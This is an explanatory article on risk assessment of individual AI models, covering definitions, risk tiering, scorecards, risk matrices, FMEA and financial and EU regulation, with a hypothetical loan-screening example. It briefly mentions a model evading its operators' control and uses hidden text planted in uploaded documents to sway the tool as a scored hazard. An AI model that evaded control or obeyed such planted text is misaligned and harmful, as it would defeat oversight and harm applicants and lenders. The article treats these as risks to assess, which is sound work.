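# Risk assessment of individual AI models: methods, scoring and use in audits

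## What a model-level risk assessment is

A model-level risk assessment is a documented judgement of the risk from one named AI model or one version of it. Assessors set out what harm the model could do, how likely and serious that harm is, and whether their organisation may build, release or use the model. Banks have assessed their credit and pricing models this way for years because a wrong number can lose them money. Developers of large language models (programs trained on vast amounts of text, which can write, answer questions and produce computer code) now do something similar before a release, and the harms they consider include cyberattacks and biological weapons.

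"Risk" has two meanings in this work. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management — Vocabulary* (2022), whose text is identical to the international standard ISO 31073, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes unexpected benefits. Safety engineers define it more narrowly, as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives priority to the safety meaning for the most capable AI models, and EU law on AI uses it too.

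### Models, systems and organisations

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to predict, classify or generate something, and that may form the core of a larger AI system. The AI system is the model together with the software, data, safeguards and people around it in a particular use. The organisation is the company or public body that builds or runs such systems. It also faces many risks unrelated to AI, and it usually lists all its risks in a risk register, with an owner and a planned response for each.

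These distinctions matter because the same model can pose different risks in different settings. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, written for US banks, says that similar models at two banks may present different risks, and that even a sound, accurate model carries high risk if people misapply it.

Four kinds of work also need separate names:

- An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do.
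- A risk assessment is a judgement of what harm could follow from a model, and how likely and serious it would be.
- A validation is a technical check that a model performs as expected and that its users know its limits.
- An audit is an independent examination of claims or practices against stated criteria.

People most often confuse the first two. Ziosi and colleagues point out that evaluation results alone cannot express risk. A test may show that a model is good at finding flaws in software, but someone still has to work out who would use that ability, against which targets, which safeguards they would have to get past, and what damage they would do. Validation doesn't establish risk either, because a model can be more dangerous as a result of performing exactly as its developer hoped. The word "audit" covers several kinds of work. A bank's internal auditors, for example, would generally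 not repeat the validation. The Federal Reserve describes their job as judging whether the bank's practices for managing model risk are rigorous and effective.

In ISO vocabulary, "risk evaluation" means comparing an estimated risk with a criterion, not running tests on a model.

### An example: screening loan applications

A hypothetical lender screens 40,000 loan applications a year with an AI tool. The tool reads each applicant's form, payslips and bank statements, writes a summary, and recommends approval, refusal or a closer look. A loan officer makes the final decision. The tool is built on a general-purpose language model, which the lender licenses from the model's developer. The developer sells the same model to hospitals, software firms and other customers.

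Both companies may write a risk assessment with the same model's name on the cover, and the two documents will have little in common.

| | The developer | The lender |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the assessment | The model version, in whatever hands | The same version inside the screening tool |
| Harms in view | Help with cyberattacks or weapons; a model that evades its operators' control | Wrongful refusals, loans that borrowers cannot repay, unequal treatment of applicants |
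| Evidence within reach | Training data, tests on versions without safeguards, usage across all customers | Past applications with known outcomes, its own tests, whatever the developer discloses |
| Safeguards within reach | Further training, filters, limits on who gets access | Checks by staff, limits on use, a manual fallback, another supplier |

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, also covers models and not AI systems. Developers who sign it assess systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. They must also consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software into which others may build the model. That might lead a developer to think about lending tools in general, but probably not about this lender's applicants.

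Both assessments can miss the same harm. Suppose the model writes less favourable summaries for applicants from one ethnic group. The lender might assume that the developer has tested for this, but according to Bengio and colleagues, most developers' safety policies concentrate on weapons, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, and only a minority cover harms such as unlawful discrimination at scale. The lender should therefore test for this itself, even though it may never see the model's code or training data.

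### The sequence of work

The Bureau of Indian Standards vocabulary defines risk assessment as identifying risks, analysing them, and comparing the results with criteria. A full round for one model also involves a good deal of work before and after these steps, and runs roughly as follows.

The assessors first specify which version of the model they are assessing and what people will use it for. The version matters because a developer may run several side by side with different safeguards, and test results from one are weak evidence about another. For general-purpose models, the intended uses are too narrow a scope. Ziosi and colleagues want assessors to list unintended uses and foreseeable misuse as well, and find that most organisations do not do so systematically. Assessors should also set the criterion, meaning the level of risk that the organisation will accept, at this stage, because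 a team that has already seen the results can choose a criterion that the model passes.

Assessors next identify hazards, which are features or behaviours of the model that could lead to harm. They can use engineering methods such as failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team breaks a system into its elements and asks how each could fail, why, with what effect, and what already guards against it. A fishbone diagram works backwards from a bad event to its possible causes. Assessors also read databases of past AI incidents, though many of these depend on voluntary reports and may over-represent incidents that drew publicity. For the loan tool, hazards might include misread payslips, invented figures in a summary, and text that an applicant has hidden in an uploaded document to sway the recommendation.

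Analysis means estimating how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. The evidence includes evaluations, incident records, expert interviews and data on actual use. The European Commission's chapter lets developers choose the format of the estimate. A developer may write "moderate", place the risk in a matrix as unlikely but of high impact, or pair a range of percentages with a range of damages in euros. The choice matters because "moderate" is very hard to refute, even after events that would show a percentage was wrong.

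The assessors then compare the estimate with the criterion. Some older industries have numerical criteria. Ziosi and colleagues note that a 1988 US Federal Aviation Administration rule limits failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers mostly use a capability threshold instead, which is a level of dangerous ability at which they must act. This threshold is a proxy for risk, because it leaves out most of the factors that determine whether anyone is harmed.

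If the risk is too high, the assessors choose safeguards. Under safety standards, they should first try to design the hazard out, then add guards, and rely on warnings and instructions last, because guards can fail and people may ignore instructions. For a language model, the nearest counterparts are keeping dangerous material out of the training data, filtering inputs and outputs, and publishing rules of use. The ranking carries over imperfectly, because early evidence cited by Ziosi and colleagues suggests that filtering training data may keep specialist scientific knowledge out of a model, but not simpler tendencies such as toxic language.

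### Risk before and after safeguards

With the safeguards chosen, the assessors go round again and estimate what is left. Inherent risk is the risk before anyone counts the safeguards, and residual risk is what remains after them. (The Federal Reserve uses "inherent risk" more narrowly, for the risk that comes from a model's complexity, assumptions and data.)

Suppose the lender's tests show that the tool misreads income badly enough to change its recommendation in 1 application out of 100. With 40,000 applications a year, that makes 400 wrong recommendations. If the loan officers check the documents and catch three-quarters of the errors, 100 get through. If they catch only half, 200 do. The residual risk therefore depends heavily on how carefully the officers read, and people tend to rely on automated recommendations without enough scrutiny (automation bias). To know its residual risk,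 the lender has to test the officers as well as the model.

Safeguards can also create risks. For example, a compulsory check by an officer might delay an urgent loan by a week. Residual risk can include risks that nobody has identified, according to a note in the Bureau of Indian Standards vocabulary. This is a reason to distrust any residual risk figure very close to zero.

Developers who follow the European chapter similarly report the risk with safeguards in place alongside the risk when testers have drawn out as much of the model's ability as they can. Many developers also rely on marginal risk, which is how much a model adds to the risk that existing models or other technologies already pose. Marginal risk is worth knowing, but the baseline changes. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if each company measures against its own last model or a competitor's, the total risk can rise without anyone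 detecting it.

### Approval, record and review

Someone with the authority to accept the risk then decides whether to accept it. Developers who sign the European Commission's chapter proceed only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and start another round of assessment. Developers still largely make this judgement themselves. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

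The assessors record the decision and the reasoning behind it. In Europe, the developer does this in a Model Report, which it sends to the EU's AI Office. The report includes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Listing these conditions seems like good practice for anyone, because readers then know what would make the assessment out of date.

A change in the model, its use or the evidence calls for a review. Examples include further training, access to new tools, a serious incident, and the discovery that the original tests were poor. A European signatory that deliberately changes a model in a way that triggers an update must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. If the developer updates the lender's licensed model on its own schedule, the figure of 400 errors describes a version that the lender no longer uses. The lender therefore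 needs either a contract that keeps the version fixed or tests that it can rerun quickly.

The developer carries out these steps for the model, and the deployer, here the lender, carries them out for its own use. Neither should be the only judge of its own work, so an independent reviewer challenges the hazard list, the estimates and the claims about safeguards before approval. The Federal Reserve calls this "effective challenge" and expects the reviewer to have expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. A reviewer whom product managers can ignore will not reduce the risk by much. Outside reviewers can be less independent than they should be, since the developer may choose them, pay them and set the scope of their work. The auditor usually arrives later and examines whether the steps took place as recorded and whether they were adequate.

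### Origins and approaches

Much of this procedure comes from engineers who had to show that aircraft, reactors and other hazardous machinery were reliable enough to operate. They developed failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), as well as the practices of calculating the probability of an accident and arguing formally that a system is safe.

Banks took up the subject because of financial loss. US supervisors issued guidance on model risk on April 4, 2011, and replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other agencies. The new guidance excludes generative AI, so it does not formally cover a tool like the one in the loan example.

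The developers of the most capable AI models started later. Since 2023, several of them have published policies on what they will do as their models become more dangerous. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such policies, and twelve companies issued or updated one in 2025. Bengio and colleagues observe that these developers, unlike the aviation and nuclear industries, typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk.

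Assessors now have five main approaches to choose from, and each puts a different question first:

- Rating a model by what depends on it means placing it in a risk tier according to its purpose and the size of the decisions it affects. How much would go wrong if the model were wrong?
- Scoring hazards means listing them and grading each one for likelihood and severity. Which hazards deserve attention first?
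- Testing for dangerous capabilities means comparing a model's test results with capability thresholds. What could someone do with this model that they could not do before?
- Estimating probabilities means describing the steps from a hazard to a harm and putting a number on each. How often should we expect the harm, and how large would it be?
- Arguing a case means writing a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Why should anyone believe that the remaining risk is acceptable?

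In practice, assessors mix them. A developer under the European chapter defines its risk tiers by capability, estimates probability and severity, and then has to justify its decision to proceed. The lender would more likely start with how the tool's recommendation affects its 40,000 applicants.

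## Rating a model by what depends on it

One way to decide how closely to check a model is to consider how much harm its errors could cause. A bank using this approach gives a long independent review to a model that sets its capital reserves and a short one to a model that picks addresses for a mail campaign. The resulting risk tier determines how often staff validate the model, how much its owners must document and who has to approve it.

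The main argument for tiers is that reviewers are scarce. *Model risk tiering*, a study of practice in financial firms by Kiritz, Ravitz and Levonian, puts the inventory of a large US bank at several hundred or even thousands of models. Suppose a bank has 600 models and enough staff for 100 full validations a year. If it treats all models alike, it validates each one every six years. If it puts 60 in the top tier, it can validate those every year and do 40 full validations, or a larger number of lighter ones, among the other 540.

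Kiritz and colleagues, who had worked as consultants, bank supervisors and heads of model risk units, describe an institution that validated every model to the same high standard instead of sorting models into tiers. The resulting backlog delayed the business. To reduce the load, the model risk unit tried to exclude every model that was not statistical. This caused serious trouble with supervisors, because some of the excluded models were used for stress tests and to detect money laundering. Kiritz and colleagues also cite anecdotal evidence that some firms failed to check simple but very risky models rigorously.

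Those simple models are a good reason not to allocate reviewers by technical difficulty alone. A short formula used for a large decision can do much more damage than an intricate model that affects almost nothing. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for Asian securities firms, made a similar argument about AI when it told Singapore's central bank that oversight should depend on an AI tool's context, use and impact.

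### Materiality in the US guidance

US bank supervisors have organised their current guidance around this idea. The Federal Reserve issued it as SR 26-2 on April 17, 2026, with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Kiritz and colleagues think its 2011 predecessor, SR 11-7, probably drove the spread of tiering. The OCC withdrew several related documents along with the 2011 guidance, including a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

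The Federal Reserve and the other agencies separate three things:

- Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions. A bank can often measure it, for example by the size of the portfolio that the model covers.
- Purpose is the nature and importance of the model's job. A model that helps a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally ranks above one that does neither.
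- Inherent risk, in the narrow sense that the agencies give it, comes from the model's own design and data.

Exposure and purpose together determine materiality. The overall model risk then depends on inherent risk considered in light of materiality, though the agencies give no formula for combining the two. Roughly, inherent risk is how easily the model could be wrong, and materiality is how much an error would matter. Kiritz and colleagues compare this to how a bank analyses a loan, using the probability that the borrower defaults and the loss if that happens.

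A model can be highly material because of exposure or purpose, and either is enough to warrant more rigorous oversight. If a bank judges a model immaterial on both counts, it can limit its work to identifying the model, monitoring its performance, and watching for conditions that might make the model material.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, though a smaller bank with many complex models may also need it. The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it. The law firm Davis Polk calls this a deliberate departure from examiners' long practice of treating the 2011 guidance as if it had the force of law. Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices.

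The agencies excluded generative AI and agentic AI (models that carry out tasks with some independence) from their guidance. A bank must use its own governance practices to decide on suitable controls for these models. In April the OCC said the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic models. The guidance still covers an older statistical credit model that does much the same job as the loan-screening tool.

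The agencies' definition of model risk is also limited to the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. If the tool wrongly refuses someone a small loan, the lender loses a little interest, but the applicant may lose the car they need for work. A lender that followed the definition literally would count the applicant's loss only to the extent that it led to lawsuits, fines or lost business.

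### The Canadian, British and Singaporean rules

Three other financial supervisors also tie scrutiny to stakes, but they differ on which firms and harms to include.

| Authority | Firms in scope | Basis of the rating | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies (SR 26-2) | Mainly banks above $30 billion in assets | Exposure, purpose and inherent risk | Since April 17, 2026; not enforceable |
| Canada's OSFI (E-23) | All federally regulated financial institutions | The model's vulnerabilities and the materiality of its impacts | From May 1, 2027 |
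| UK's PRA (SS1/23) | Firms with approval to calculate capital requirements with internal models | Materiality and complexity | Since May 17, 2024 |
| Singapore's MAS | All financial institutions, for all forms of AI | Impact, complexity and reliance, in the 2025 proposal | In stages, October 2027 and October 2028 |

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises banks and insurers. Its *Guideline E-23* (2025) covers all models, including AI. Until it takes effect, an older version applies only to deposit-taking institutions, according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq. Under the new guideline, institutions must support their ratings with clear, measurable criteria, including the size and growth of the portfolio, the model's autonomy and the reliability of its data. The criteria also include the model's effects on customers, so a loan applicant's loss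 counts in the rating. The rating determines the depth of review, the documentation, the monitoring and the seniority of the person who approves the model.

During OSFI's consultation, firms asked whether low-risk uses of generative AI, such as summarising documents with ChatGPT, could be exempt from the requirements for high-risk models. In the letter published with *Guideline E-23*, the regulator replied that institutions may decide this based on how and where they use the model in their organisation. The same language model could therefore have a low rating in the marketing department and a high one in lending. OSFI also wants institutions to rate each outside model separately, even one from a parent company, because the parent's rating may not reflect the risk to a subsidiary.

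The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, set out its expectations in five principles in *SS1/23* (2023), which applies to banks, building societies and some investment firms that have permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. *Model risk management*, a guide to the principles by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, explains that materiality should take in both numerical measures, such as exposure size and book value, and qualitative factors. Firms should also periodically validate the tiering method itself, according to a summary on JD Supra. This seems sensible, since a bad tiering method can misdirect every later check.

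The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, issued the newest rules on October 7, 2026. Tan (2026) reported in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* that institutions may implement them in phases. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* gives October 2027 as the date for the requirements on oversight and risk management systems, and a year later for those on controls over the AI life cycle. The rules cover generative AI and AI agents, which the US agencies deferred, but MAS still plans to consult in 2027 on whether agents need additional guidance.

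Another summary on Mondaq describes MAS's earlier recommendations to banks, which judged materiality by the AI's impact on the customer, the bank and other stakeholders, by its complexity, and by the bank's reliance on it. The proposed guidelines used the same three dimensions, according to the announcement carried in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025). Reliance is a useful addition for the loan tool. If officers have stopped reading the payslips themselves, the lender relies on the tool far more than its written procedure implies.

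The supervisors also disagree about whether a rating should take safeguards into account. OSFI bases the rating on inherent risk, although it asks institutions to track residual risk for senior management. According to Lexplosion Solutions' *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* (2026), the proposed Singapore guidelines called for ratings of both. Kiritz and colleagues prefer inherent risk because a tier that depends on controls can alternate between high and low. A poorly controlled model lands in a high tier, which brings more controls. Those controls lower the tier at the next review, and the lower tier then lets them lapse. Their point applies to the tier that sets the amount of scrutiny. A separate figure for residual risk does no harm, and someone deciding whether to approve the model needs it.

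### Scorecards and decision trees

Most firms assign tiers with a scorecard, and a few use a decision tree. Kiritz and colleagues reproduce a tree that Mankotia and Joshi proposed in 2013. The assessor first asks whether the model measures risk, price or value. If it doesn't, it is low-risk. If it does, the assessor asks whether the firm uses it for critical decisions or for regulatory or financial reporting, and then whether the exposure exceeds a set amount. The model is high-risk if both answers are yes, moderate-risk if only one is, and low-risk if neither is.

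Anyone can follow such a tree, and it doesn't produce a number that looks more exact than it is. But a single yes-or-no answer can decide the rating. The owner of the loan tool could say, with some justification, that it summarises documents and does not measure risk, price or value. The tool would then get a low rating at the first question.

A scorecard bases the decision on more questions. The study's sample scorecard has four factors, each worth a fixed number of points out of 100: materiality, regulatory exposure, complexity and operations. Operations, for example, is worth 10 points. Five depend on whether the model runs on users' own computing tools, such as spreadsheets, and five on the number of users, graded from 1 to 4. A model that runs on such tools and has a user grade of 2 gets 5 points for the tools and 2.5 for the number of users, for a total of 7.5.

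A model needs a total of 50 to be in tier 2 and 80 to be in tier 1, the highest. Any model the bank uses in capital stress tests goes into tier 1 automatically, so one model in the sample is in tier 1 with a score of only 59. The head of model risk can also add points. In another case this raises a score from 33 to 43, which is still too low for tier 2.

None of these numbers comes from data on how often models fail. Designers typically choose weights that seem reasonable, run the inventory through the scorecard, and adjust the weights until the results match expert opinion. (A firm that already has tiers can use regression to find weights that reproduce them.) The first attempt often puts too many models in the top tier. As a rule of thumb, Kiritz and colleagues consider a tier too narrow if it holds fewer than about 10% of the models, and a higher tier too broad if it holds more than about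 30–40%.

Tiers that firms tune in this way are relative. A firm can use them to decide which of its own models to examine first, but not to judge whether any of them is safe. If every model in the inventory were dangerous, a scorecard calibrated to those proportions would still put most of them below the top tier. A "tier 2" at one bank also isn't equivalent to a "tier 2" at another, because a bank with $1 billion in assets and one with $1 trillion are unlikely to use the same exposure threshold.

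### Scoring the loan-screening tool

Suppose the lender uses a simpler scorecard, with complexity, exposure and purpose each graded from 1 to 5. An average of 4 or more means high risk, 2.5 to just under 4 means medium, and anything lower means low. The screening tool gets 4 for complexity, because the lender can't inspect the language model but its officers can at least compare the summaries with the documents. It gets 2 for exposure, because these are small loans that make up a minor part of the lender's business. It gets 5 for purpose, because it influences who receives credit. Here it is beside two other hypothetical models at the same lender:

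| Model | Complexity | Exposure | Purpose | Average | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI screening tool | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3.7 | Medium |
| Sales forecast for the annual budget | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3.7 | Medium |
| Credit score with five variables | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2.7 | Medium |

The screening tool has the same average as the sales forecast because its low exposure grade offsets its high grade for purpose, even though a bad recommendation can lead to someone being refused a loan and a bad forecast only makes a budget inaccurate. The average understates the credit score's risk even more. Using the score can lead to the same refusals as using the AI tool, but because the score is simple, it is rated only just above the low tier.

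The lender could correct this with an override rule that puts any model that influences whether a person gets credit in the high tier, whatever its average. The AI tool and the credit score would then move up, and the sales forecast would stay where it is. The rule also fits the US guidance better than the average does, since the agencies let purpose alone make a model highly material.

The lender should word the rule narrowly. If a 5 on any factor were enough to move a model up, the sales forecast and every complicated model would move up too, and the top tier would soon be too crowded to help the lender set priorities. Firms can also limit who may override the tool and in which direction. Kiritz and colleagues note that some firms let the head of model risk raise a model's tier but not lower it.

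### Canada's public questionnaire

Canada's federal government has a publicly available scorecard, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Under the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department must complete it before using a system that makes or supports administrative decisions about people or businesses. The directive doesn't bind private lenders, but it would apply to a department that used such a system to screen applications for a public loan programme.

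In the edition that followed the directive's 2023 review, the risk questions cover the project, the system, the algorithm, the type of decision, its impact and the data. The impact questions concern people's rights, health and economic interests, and whether the effects are reversible and how long they last. The answers add up to a raw impact score. A separate set of questions gives points for mitigation, such as consulting affected groups, testing data for bias, protecting privacy and offering a way to appeal. A department deducts 15% from its raw score if it earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, and nothing otherwise.

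The result, as a percentage of the maximum, gives one of four levels:

| Level | Score | Main consequences in the 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | As for level I, plus peer review |
| III, high | 51–75% | Peer review, a human makes the final decision, and the deputy head of the department approves the system |
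| IV, very high | 76–100% | More demanding peer review, a human makes the final decision, and the Treasury Board approves the system |

A loan programme with a raw score of 58%, for example, is at level III. With 79% of the mitigation points it stays there, but with 80% its score falls to 49.3% and it moves to level II, where the system may decide without a human. A better plan for consultation and data quality could thus remove the duty to have a person make the final decision. Kiritz and colleagues warn about this circularity, although the size of the deduction limits it, because a programme with a raw score of 65% cannot fall below level III even with full mitigation points.

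The questionnaire counts harm to the people affected by a decision, which the US definition of model risk mostly leaves out. Departments must also publish their results, so outsiders can compare the answers with what is known about the programme. The Treasury Board amended the directive again in 2025, so departments need to check the current edition for their exact duties.

### High-risk uses in the EU's AI Act

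The EU's AI Act also rates AI by use, but it relies on listed categories instead of points. Some systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as certain medical devices. Others are high-risk because they serve a listed purpose in one of eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Once the relevant duties apply, providers of high-risk systems must manage the systems' risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible.

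The list includes evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals, except to detect financial fraud. A tool that screens personal loans therefore seems clearly high-risk, but the same tool would fall outside this category in a department that lends only to companies.

The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which includes automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's economic situation. The loan tool does this when it reads a bank statement and recommends refusal, so it doesn't qualify for the exemption even though an officer makes the final decision.

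A legal list works like an override rule without a scorecard, so small loans or a simple design cannot lower a model's risk class. But a lender with 400 applicants a year is in the same class as one with 40,000, so the list gives a supervisor little help in deciding which to visit first. It also covers only the harmful uses that legislators anticipated.

### Owners who understate, and uses that grow

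The people who know a model best usually have a reason to want a low tier, because a high tier means more documents, more testing and a later launch. They also supply much of the information behind the rating. In the firms that Kiritz and colleagues observed, the model's owner was generally responsible for collecting the data, often through a questionnaire. Owners certified their answers on a "best efforts" basis, and some firms did not ask them to attest to accuracy. Even honest owners interpreted the same questions differently.

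Firms can limit a model owner's influence over the rating in several ways. The model risk group can check the owner's answers and make the final decision on the tier, which the owner can appeal. OSFI allows a provisional rating at the start, which an independent reviewer may later challenge and the model's approver must affirm. Internal auditors can examine the whole process. Designers can also favour inputs that are hard for the owner to distort, such as the number of customers or the value of the portfolio.

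These defences work better for exposure than for purpose. An owner can't easily hide 40,000 applications, but can truthfully describe the loan tool as "decision support". To find out how much depends on the tool, a reviewer would need to check how often officers depart from its recommendation. If they follow it in 98 cases out of 100, the tool more or less makes the decision, and the rating should reflect that. The objection is therefore strong against tiers based only on a form, but giving reviewers access to records of use makes it much weaker.

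The other common objection is that a low rating can go out of date. Suppose the lender bought the language model to summarise internal emails and gave it the lowest tier. A loan officer then tries it on a long application, colleagues do the same, and within a few months the model influences hundreds of decisions. Nobody has changed the model, so a rule requiring review after a technical update would not apply.

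Under the US guidance, a bank should monitor even immaterial models for signs that they may become material. OSFI, the Canadian regulator, wants institutions to review ratings regularly and after trigger events, including a material change in how a model is used. It also lets them exempt models of negligible risk from most requirements if they approve and track the exemptions. Most firms in the tiering study reassessed tiers at least once a year.

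An annual review could still miss several months of growth in the use of a tool that any employee can open in a browser. The lender would do better to write down triggers for a new review when it assigns the low tier, such as a new department using the tool, a doubling of its users, or its first use on a customer's file. Technical limits on access are stronger still, because they don't rely on anyone remembering to report a change.

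Neither remedy helps the developer of the language model much, because the developer can't list everything that depends on the model across all its customers. The developer could give the model the highest tier and leave it there. That would justify plenty of scrutiny, but reviewers still wouldn't know which harms to look for.

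## Scoring hazards by likelihood and severity

A reviewer who knows only that the loan-screening tool is in the top tier still has to decide what to check first. Reviewers commonly score each hazard for likelihood and severity, then start with the highest-scoring one.

The reasons for scoring individual hazards are mostly practical. If an assessment names a specific hazard, such as misread dates on payslips, engineers can add a check for it and test whether the check works, which they couldn't do with only a rating of "high risk". Scores also make disagreements easier to settle, since a critic has to say which hazard is missing or which grade is wrong. Finally, the method needs very little data. According to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), people praise risk matrices most when they have few or no data, as is often true of a team about to launch a new AI tool.

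### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood categories along one axis and severity categories along the other. Each cell has a rating, such as low, medium or high, and usually a traffic-light colour. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) says assessors should fix these ratings before they place any specific risk in the grid. Otherwise a team could choose a cell's rating to suit the hazard.

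The scores depend heavily on how the team defines its categories. Vatanpour and colleagues adapted theirs from Britain's National Health Service. Medium severity there includes an injury that adds 4 to 15 days to a hospital stay, and very high severity includes death. The lender would need its own definitions. Medium might mean a wrongful refusal that the lender corrects on appeal, and very high might mean unlawfully refusing hundreds of applicants.

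Assessors can't add up the ratings, so no number of low ratings can be combined into a medium one, even though thirty low-rated faults in the loan tool may together do more harm than one medium-rated fault.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) adds a third score, for detectability. The team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detectability, and multiplies the three to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. The detectability scale is reversed, so 1 means the team would almost certainly catch the failure in time and 10 means it almost certainly wouldn't.

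Here is how the lender might score two of its hazards:

| Hazard | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an uploaded document makes the tool recommend approval | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 |
| The tool misreads a date on a payslip and marks the application incomplete | 4 | 5 | 3 | 60 |

The hidden text gets a 9 because a gang that discovered the trick could use it on many applications before anyone noticed. It gets a 3 for detectability because the lender scans uploads for invisible text. A misread date only delays the applicant by a few days while an officer resolves it.

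The lender would therefore fix the dates first, which could easily be a mistake. Suppose misread dates waste $10 of staff time 2,000 times a year, or $20,000 a year, while a hidden-text fraud succeeds once every five years and costs $500,000, or $100,000 a year on average. The fraud then costs five times as much as the misread dates, despite its lower priority number.

### Why multiplying ranks is doubtful

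The grades in an FMEA are ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad, and multiplying the grades only makes sense if it is. Multiplying runners' finishing positions in two races has the same problem, because the positions don't show whether a runner won by a second or an hour.

Harms and frequencies vary so widely that teams often define each step on a scale as a multiple of the step below. On the frequency scale that Vatanpour and colleagues used, for example, each step covers frequencies about ten times higher than the one before. If every step on all three FMEA scales stood for the same multiple, the grades would work like logarithms, and the lender should add them instead of multiplying them. The hidden text would then get 9 + 2 + 3 = 14 and the misread date 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, so the same judgements would produce the opposite ranking.

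Very different hazards can also get the same priority number. The 1,000 possible combinations of grades give only 120 different priority numbers, and 24 of those combinations give 60. A hazard with a 60 could be a rare catastrophic failure or a trivial one that the team would never notice. One remedy is to require a fix or a senior manager's signature for any hazard with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its priority number.

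Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example under 10%, partly because very different risks fall in the same category (range compression).

Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than chance when severe hazards are rarer than mild ones. Suppose a two-by-two matrix scores severity and frequency from 0 to 1, with the line between low and high at 0.5, and the two values for each hazard add up to 0.75. A hazard with severity 0.6 and frequency 0.15 gets a medium rating because its severity is high, though its risk, the product of the two, is only 0.09. A hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 gets a low rating, but its risk is 0.14. Every medium hazard here carries less risk than every low one, so a manager would do better choosing between them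 at random than following the matrix.

More severe hazards are often less frequent in practice, because organisations work hardest to prevent their worst accidents. Vatanpour and colleagues found a strong negative correlation (−0.81) between severity and frequency in Canadian data on 12 infection hazards from donated blood, including HIV and hepatitis C. The matrix's low-risk category alone contained risks that differed by a factor of a thousand. But the matrix never put a smaller risk in a higher category than a larger one among the real infections. Vatanpour and colleagues found that error only after adding four data points generated from a curve fitted to the real ones.

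They concluded that people should keep using risk matrices to inform decisions but not to drive them. That seems right, though the test offered few chances to find errors in the matrix because none of the 12 infections fell in the high-risk categories.

Graders also cause problems by avoiding the ends of a scale. Eight2Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a blog post, cites an analysis by the risk consultant Douglas Hubbard in which 75% of answers on a five-point scale were 3 or 4. When most hazards have similar scores, a change of one point can move a hazard past many others in the ranking. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, lists this "centering bias" among the known deficiencies of risk matrices. Its article covers a study of 30 oil-industry papers, all of which recommended using matrices.

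Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, defends matrices as a quick way to get results from a well-run workshop and present them concisely. Talbot also objects that Cox's paper contains only one table of consequences, which is poorly defined, and no proper descriptions of likelihood. Better definitions would reduce arguments about what "medium" means, but very different risks could still share a cell, and multiplying ranks would still be invalid. The defence is therefore strong for a first sorting of hazards, where the differences are large, but weak for close calls such as 60 against 54.

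### A score for AI agents

Software security teams already score flaws in programs from 0 to 10 using a standard method, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An assessor answers fixed questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network, what access they need first, and how badly they could damage data or services. Experts sorted the possible sets of answers into groups and gave each group a score, which the CVSS calculator lowers for milder cases within the group.

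OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, has extended this to AI agents in its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). The reasoning is that a flaw does more damage in an agent that can act on its own than in a passive program. In version 0.5, assessors grade ten features of the agent:

- autonomy, goal-driven planning and the ability to modify itself
- use of tools, persistent memory and sensitivity to context
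- changes of identity or permissions, and interaction with other agents
- unpredictability and opacity

Each feature gets 0 if it is absent, 0.5 if it is limited and 1 if it is fully present. The sum is the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS), and the formula is:

AIVSS = (CVSS base score + AARS) ÷ 2 × threat multiplier

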